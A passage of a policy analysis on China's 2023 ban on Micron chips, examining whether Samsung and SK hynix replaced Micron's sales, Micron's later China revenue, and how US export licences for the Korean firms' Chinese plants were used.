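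It was also unclear how much the Korean companies would gain. Industry officials told Hwang that YMTC and CXMT would take much of Micron's business and might also cut into the Korean firms' share. A former Samsung official told Kim that the ban was unlikely to benefit the two companies much. Seoul had little to gain from announcing a policy while the benefit was in doubt and Washington and Beijing were both watching. Its vagueness looks more like a fairly sensible way to leave the companies free to trade without insulting Washington than like indecision.

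### Who would pay for a united front?

Snyder thought the allies should deal with the ban together instead of letting Korean firms pursue a larger market share. He expected China to want its own companies to expand at home and abroad over the long term, so any sales that Samsung and SK hynix picked up might not last. This is a good argument against building a strategy on Micron's misfortune, but it is less convincing as a reason to turn away orders during a slump, when even a year of extra sales would help.

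Zack Cooper, the former National Security Council official, told Kim that a united front would be best but would take time to build, "because there are real economic costs". He said the two governments did not yet have mechanisms for a united response and that creating them should be a high priority.

Cooper did not spell out what such a mechanism would contain, but the allies lacked a way to share the cost in 2023. If Samsung and SK hynix had refused to replace Micron's sales in China, they would have lost revenue, while Micron would have kept some bargaining power and the United States would have gained a deterrent against future bans. Each Korean company also had to consider that the other might take any order it refused. McCaul and Gallagher wrote that Washington must "instill confidence" that it would stand by its allies against future intimidation (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023).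 They did not propose compensation or a promise that Micron would refuse to replace Samsung's sales if China banned Samsung.

Cheong Inkyo, who succeeded Ahn as trade minister, later made the same complaint about other restrictions. He said there should be "some kind of carrots" for countries and companies that tried in good faith to comply with American chip curbs, Bloomberg's *South Korea seeks incentives from US to curb semiconductor exports to China* reported.

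### The G7 and Japan

The G7 had just begun, on paper, to build what Cooper wanted. On 20 May, the day before the ban, leaders of the G7 (2023), meeting in Hiroshima, launched a Coordination Platform on Economic Coercion. They promised to share early warnings, consult one another, explore joint responses and, where appropriate, support the "targeted states, economies and entities". They declared that attempts to weaponise economic dependence would "fail and face consequences". They did not name China, but VOA reported that the platform was understood to be aimed at it.

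China announced its ban on Micron a day later, and the ban fitted the description well. But the G7 leaders had committed only to coordinating "in accordance with our respective legal systems" and had said nothing about companies giving up sales. South Korea, whose companies mattered most, was not a G7 member, though the leaders did say they would work with partners outside the group.

Japan, which McCaul and Gallagher had also named in their June letter, held the G7 presidency that year. Its leading memory maker, Kioxia, had 19.1% of the NAND market at the end of 2022, against Micron's 10.7%, according to Asia Times. Japan had no comparable DRAM maker of its own, so it could have replaced only Micron's NAND chips, which were the smaller part of the company's business.

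Japan does not seem to have replied publicly to the chairmen or committed to restraining Kioxia. It did support Micron by subsidizing its chip production in Japan. Even before the ban, Rahm Emanuel, the American ambassador, had presented an investment deal between Japan and Micron as a model for confronting Chinese coercion, the South China Morning Post reported. That autumn the Japanese government approved about $1.3 billion in subsidies for Micron's plant. In October, Japan's industry minister said the policy was meant to secure advanced chips for the country's own economic security, and the ministry, METI, promised strong support to Kioxia at the same time. The subsidies helped Micron but did not stop a competitor from selling to Micron's former customers in China.

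Washington's later requests to Seoul were more familiar. Fortune (2024) reported that in 2024 American officials asked South Korea to restrict the flow to China of equipment and technology for making advanced logic and memory chips, much as the United States had done in 2022. The Asia Business Daily's *Follow-up Measures After Last Year's Camp David Trilateral Summit* reported that the industry ministers of the United States, Japan and South Korea held their first three-way meeting in June 2024 and agreed to coordinate export controls. Such controls limit what China can learn to make, whereas the April 2023 request had concerned finished memory chips that Chinese customers could lawfully buy from any seller except Micron.

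## Did Samsung and SK hynix take Micron's place, and did Washington use its leverage?

Samsung and SK hynix probably took most of the data-centre sales that Micron lost in China in 2023, though the evidence comes from what people in the trade told reporters, not from shipment records. By 2025 Chinese memory makers were gaining too. The Commerce Department could have attached conditions to the permissions that both Korean companies needed for their Chinese plants, but it never publicly linked those permissions to Micron's lost sales.

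### Who gained in 2023

Three months after the ban, analysts and people in the industry told Che, in *Tech war*, that Micron had previously held about 15% of China's server DRAM market and that the restrictions had mostly benefited Samsung and SK hynix. An executive at a memory controller maker, speaking anonymously, called the two Korean companies "the premier choice of replacement". The Chinese companies YMTC and CXMT were struggling to catch up because of American export restrictions. In May 2023, Korean industry officials had expected them to take much of Micron's business, but that forecast seems to have been wrong for server memory, at least at first.

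The testimony is believable, since Samsung and SK hynix had suitable chips and idle factories. But a controller company's executive knows which brands customers ask for, not how many chips Samsung shipped. Each supplier's shipments of server DRAM to Chinese customers before and after the ban would be better evidence. The Korean companies' total revenue from China would be a poor substitute, because it includes memory for phones and laptops and because memory prices slumped in 2023 and later soared. That revenue could have risen or fallen whether or not they took Micron's customers.

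### An illustration with 100 units

Suppose Chinese data centres want 100 units of server DRAM a year and Micron had been supplying 15. Suppose also that Samsung and SK hynix have enough idle capacity to supply all 15, while CXMT, whose chips are less advanced, can add only 3. All of these numbers except the 15 are invented.

| Illustrative case | Samsung and SK hynix add | CXMT adds | Units missing |
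|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody holds back | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| The Korean companies hold back | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| The Korean companies hold back and Washington restricts CXMT | 0 | 0 | 15 |

On these numbers, restricting CXMT alone would have achieved nothing in 2023, because the Korean companies would have supplied 15 units instead of 12. Korean restraint would have left Chinese buyers short. But if CXMT later grew enough to add all 15 units itself, Korean restraint would only hand the sales to a Chinese company. This is presumably why Gallagher asked for both Korean restraint and restrictions on CXMT.

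The table makes the policy look better than it was in two ways. Putting CXMT on the Entity List would cut it off from American machines and parts, but it could keep selling chips made on machines it already had, so the third case would take time to come about. Chinese buyers could also seek memory through distributors or, where the vague ban allowed it, keep buying from Micron. The idle capacity was also temporary, since the glut had become a shortage by 2026.

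A rise in Korean sales would not prove much, as the same numbers show. Suppose demand doubles to 200 units and Micron sells none of them. Its rivals' sales rise from 85 to 200, an increase of 115. At its old share Micron would have sold 30, so only 30 of the extra 115 units are sales it lost, and the rivals would have sold the other 85 anyway.

### Micron leaves China's data centres

Demand in China grew quickly. Investment in computing data centres there rose ninefold in 2024, to 24.7 billion yuan ($3.4 billion), according to *Micron to exit server chips business in China*, an October 2025 Reuters report carried by Air Freight News. Reuters took the figure from government procurement documents, which probably miss much private spending but cover the kind of buyer the ban was most likely to affect.

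Micron missed most of this boom. Two people briefed on the decision told Reuters that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because the business had never recovered from the ban. It would keep two Chinese customers with large data-centre operations abroad, one of them the computer maker Lenovo, and would still sell to Chinese car and phone makers. Micron's data-centre team in China had more than 300 people, and Reuters could not establish how many would lose their jobs. The company said only that the ban had affected the division and that it followed the rules wherever it did business. It was still expanding its packaging plant in Xi'an.

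Reuters named Samsung, SK hynix, YMTC and CXMT as the companies that had benefited, but did not say how much each gained. Other suppliers almost certainly gained sales, because Chinese data centres kept buying memory while Micron supplied less and less of it. The Korean companies very likely took the larger share at first, because CXMT had little to offer server makers in 2023.

Their advantage has probably shrunk since. Liu's *Micron posts record revenue on AI surge as China's memory rivals gain ground* (June 2026) reported that CXMT and YMTC were gaining market share in DRAM and NAND, although the global leaders still dominated high-bandwidth memory. The article covered the memory market in general, so it is only indirect evidence about Chinese data centres.

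### Micron's revenue from Chinese customers

Micron's accounts show more about what the company lost than about who gained it. Its 2026 financial year ended on 3 September, according to Micron's *Latest News*. Duprey (2026), in *Micron Has $14.6 Billion in China-Linked Revenue*, cites that year's annual report for revenue of $8.34 billion from customers headquartered in mainland China and $6.29 billion from those headquartered in Hong Kong. Together they made up about 11% of Micron's revenue.

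The table covers mainland customers, starting with the last full year before the ban. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Stock Analysis' *Micron Technology, Inc. (MU)*, and the 2023 figures are calculated from the growth rates it gives.

| Financial year | Total revenue | From customers headquartered in mainland China | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $30.8 billion | $3.3 billion | 11% |
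| 2023 | $15.5 billion | $2.2 billion | 14% |
| 2024 | $25.1 billion | $3.05 billion | 12% |
| 2025 | $37.4 billion | $2.64 billion | 7% |
| 2026 | $133.2 billion | $8.34 billion | 6% |

(Reuters wrote in October 2025 that Micron had made $3.4 billion, or 12% of its revenue, from mainland China in its last business year. That does not match the accounts for 2025, though 12% was the share for 2024.)

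These figures count sales by where the customer is headquartered, so they don't measure sales inside mainland China. They include sales to a Chinese company that uses Micron's chips in a data centre abroad, and leave out sales to an American company that has its servers assembled in China. In its 2025 annual report, Micron said customers headquartered outside the United States brought in about a third of its revenue, while products shipped outside the United States brought in about 80%. Micron's 2026 sales for use in mainland China could therefore be well above or below $8.34 billion.

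The ban doesn't explain the fall in 2023, because it covered only about the last three months of that financial year and Micron's revenue fell faster elsewhere than among its mainland customers. In 2024, the first full year of the ban, revenue from those customers rose by 40%, nearly returning to its 2022 level. The damage is easier to see in 2025, when revenue from mainland customers fell by 13% while the company's total revenue rose by almost half. Micron seems to have missed out on growth in China more than it lost existing business, as one would expect from a ban aimed mainly at data centres just before a data-centre boom.

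Revenue from mainland customers then tripled in 2026, but this is weak evidence that Micron was recovering in China, because prices had soared during the shortage. Micron's gross margin reached 87% in the last quarter, up from 45.7% a year earlier. The number of chips sold for the $8.34 billion may have grown much less than revenue, or not at all.

If mainland customers had still accounted for 11% of revenue in 2026, they would have brought in about $14.7 billion, about $6.3 billion more than they actually did. The ban doesn't explain the whole gap, because the AI boom greatly increased Micron's sales elsewhere and American controls have restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024.

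Micron's revenue from customers based in Hong Kong was $1.14 billion in 2025, according to Bullfincher's *Micron Technology's Revenue by Region*. It had grown more than fivefold in a year. As a result, the combined share of Micron's revenue from the mainland and Hong Kong rose from 10% to 11% in the first financial year after Reuters reported the withdrawal. It had been 16% in 2022. Manish Bhatia, Micron's president and chief operating officer, told investors in September 2026 that the company's exposure to China had been falling and would be "in the single-digit range" in the 2027 financial year, Duprey reported. He was presumably including Hong Kong, since the mainland alone was already at 6%.

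### From waivers to yearly licences

The Korean companies' waivers were due to expire in October 2023, a deadline the Commerce Department could have used as leverage. But in the week after McCaul and Gallagher sent their 1 June letter, Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, told industry officials that the department would extend the waivers for the time being. The Asia Business Daily's *US Extends Waiver on Semiconductor Export Controls to China*, which relied on the Wall Street Journal, noted that members of Congress and others were then calling for a review of the waivers to keep Korean companies from filling the gap Micron had left.

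Estevez gave up the deadline four months early, apparently without asking for anything in return. Threatening not to renew would have been clumsy anyway, because SK hynix made nearly half of its DRAM in Wuxi, and disrupting that plant would have hurt memory buyers everywhere and the American companies that sold it machines. Foreign chipmakers and Asian and European governments had also objected to the controls, South Korea most strongly. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute disagreed with giving way, telling the Journal that the controls looked "very weak" if companies as large as Samsung could do as they pleased. He was worried about China's access to technology, though, not about Micron's sales.

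A condition on customers would have been a milder use of the same power, and the arrangement that replaced the waivers allowed for one. On 13 October 2023 the department broadened the two companies' Validated End-User (VEU) authorisation, which lets an approved foreign factory receive controlled equipment without a licence for each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023) lists the programme's requirements. Factories must use the equipment only for civil purposes, protect the technology, keep records and accept reviews, and the US government must approve their customers in advance.

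The requirement that officials approve Chinese customers appears alongside the rule on civil use and is evidently meant to keep chips away from the Chinese military, though officials could in principle have used it to refuse customers who were replacing Micron's chips. The announcement did not mention Micron or set any condition about its lost sales. Estevez presented the authorisation as a sign of the close partnership with South Korea.

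SK hynix could now bring American machines into its Chinese plants more or less indefinitely (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*). The Commerce Department could no longer use regular renewals to ask for concessions, though it could still withdraw the permission.

The Trump administration did so in August 2025, when the Commerce Department called the authorisations a "Biden-era loophole" and revoked them, effective at the end of the year. SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025) reports that the department approved shipments for 2026 just before the authorisations lapsed, and that both companies must now reapply every year. The new licences limit quantities and do not allow the companies to upgrade their technology or expand capacity.

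This gave Washington a stronger hand than it had held in 2023, since the deadline now returns every year and the companies still depend heavily on their Chinese plants. TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly Exits China Server Chips* (2025) expected those plants to make 30–35% of Samsung's NAND in 2025, 35–40% of SK hynix's DRAM and 40–45% of its NAND. (These are shares of production. The companies can sell what they make in China to customers anywhere.)

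### The dispute over Dalian

In 2026 SK hynix sought licences to fill an empty cleanroom at its NAND plant in Dalian. It argued that the extra output would help pay for two plants costing about $45 billion that its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned in New York, but Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary, opposed adding capacity in China, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Commerce had not granted the licences by 4 December, when Reuters reported that Solidigm had dropped the New York project. One source also blamed a weaker NAND market, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026).

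### Were the licences ever tied to Micron?

No public record connects any of these decisions to Micron's lost sales. Members of Congress linked the two in 2023, but Commerce renewed the permissions anyway. When the department tightened them in 2025, its stated concern was how much American machines would add to chipmaking in China, not who bought the chips. Limits on the Korean companies' plants in China may help Micron a little by holding down its competitors' output, but Samsung and SK hynix can still sell chips from their current production there, or from Korea, to Chinese data centres.

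Officials may have privately asked the companies for restraint while discussing the waivers. If so, the companies either refused or held back too little for people in the industry to notice, since Che's sources were naming them as the main winners by August 2023.

The most likely reason Commerce did not press harder is that it wanted other things from the same two companies. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington risks placing heavy commercial burdens on the chipmakers whose investment and cooperation it needs. He was writing about Dalian, but the conflict already existed in 2023, when the Biden administration wanted Samsung and SK hynix to invest in the United States and comply with its controls on China. Asking them to turn away Micron's former customers as well might have strained that cooperation.
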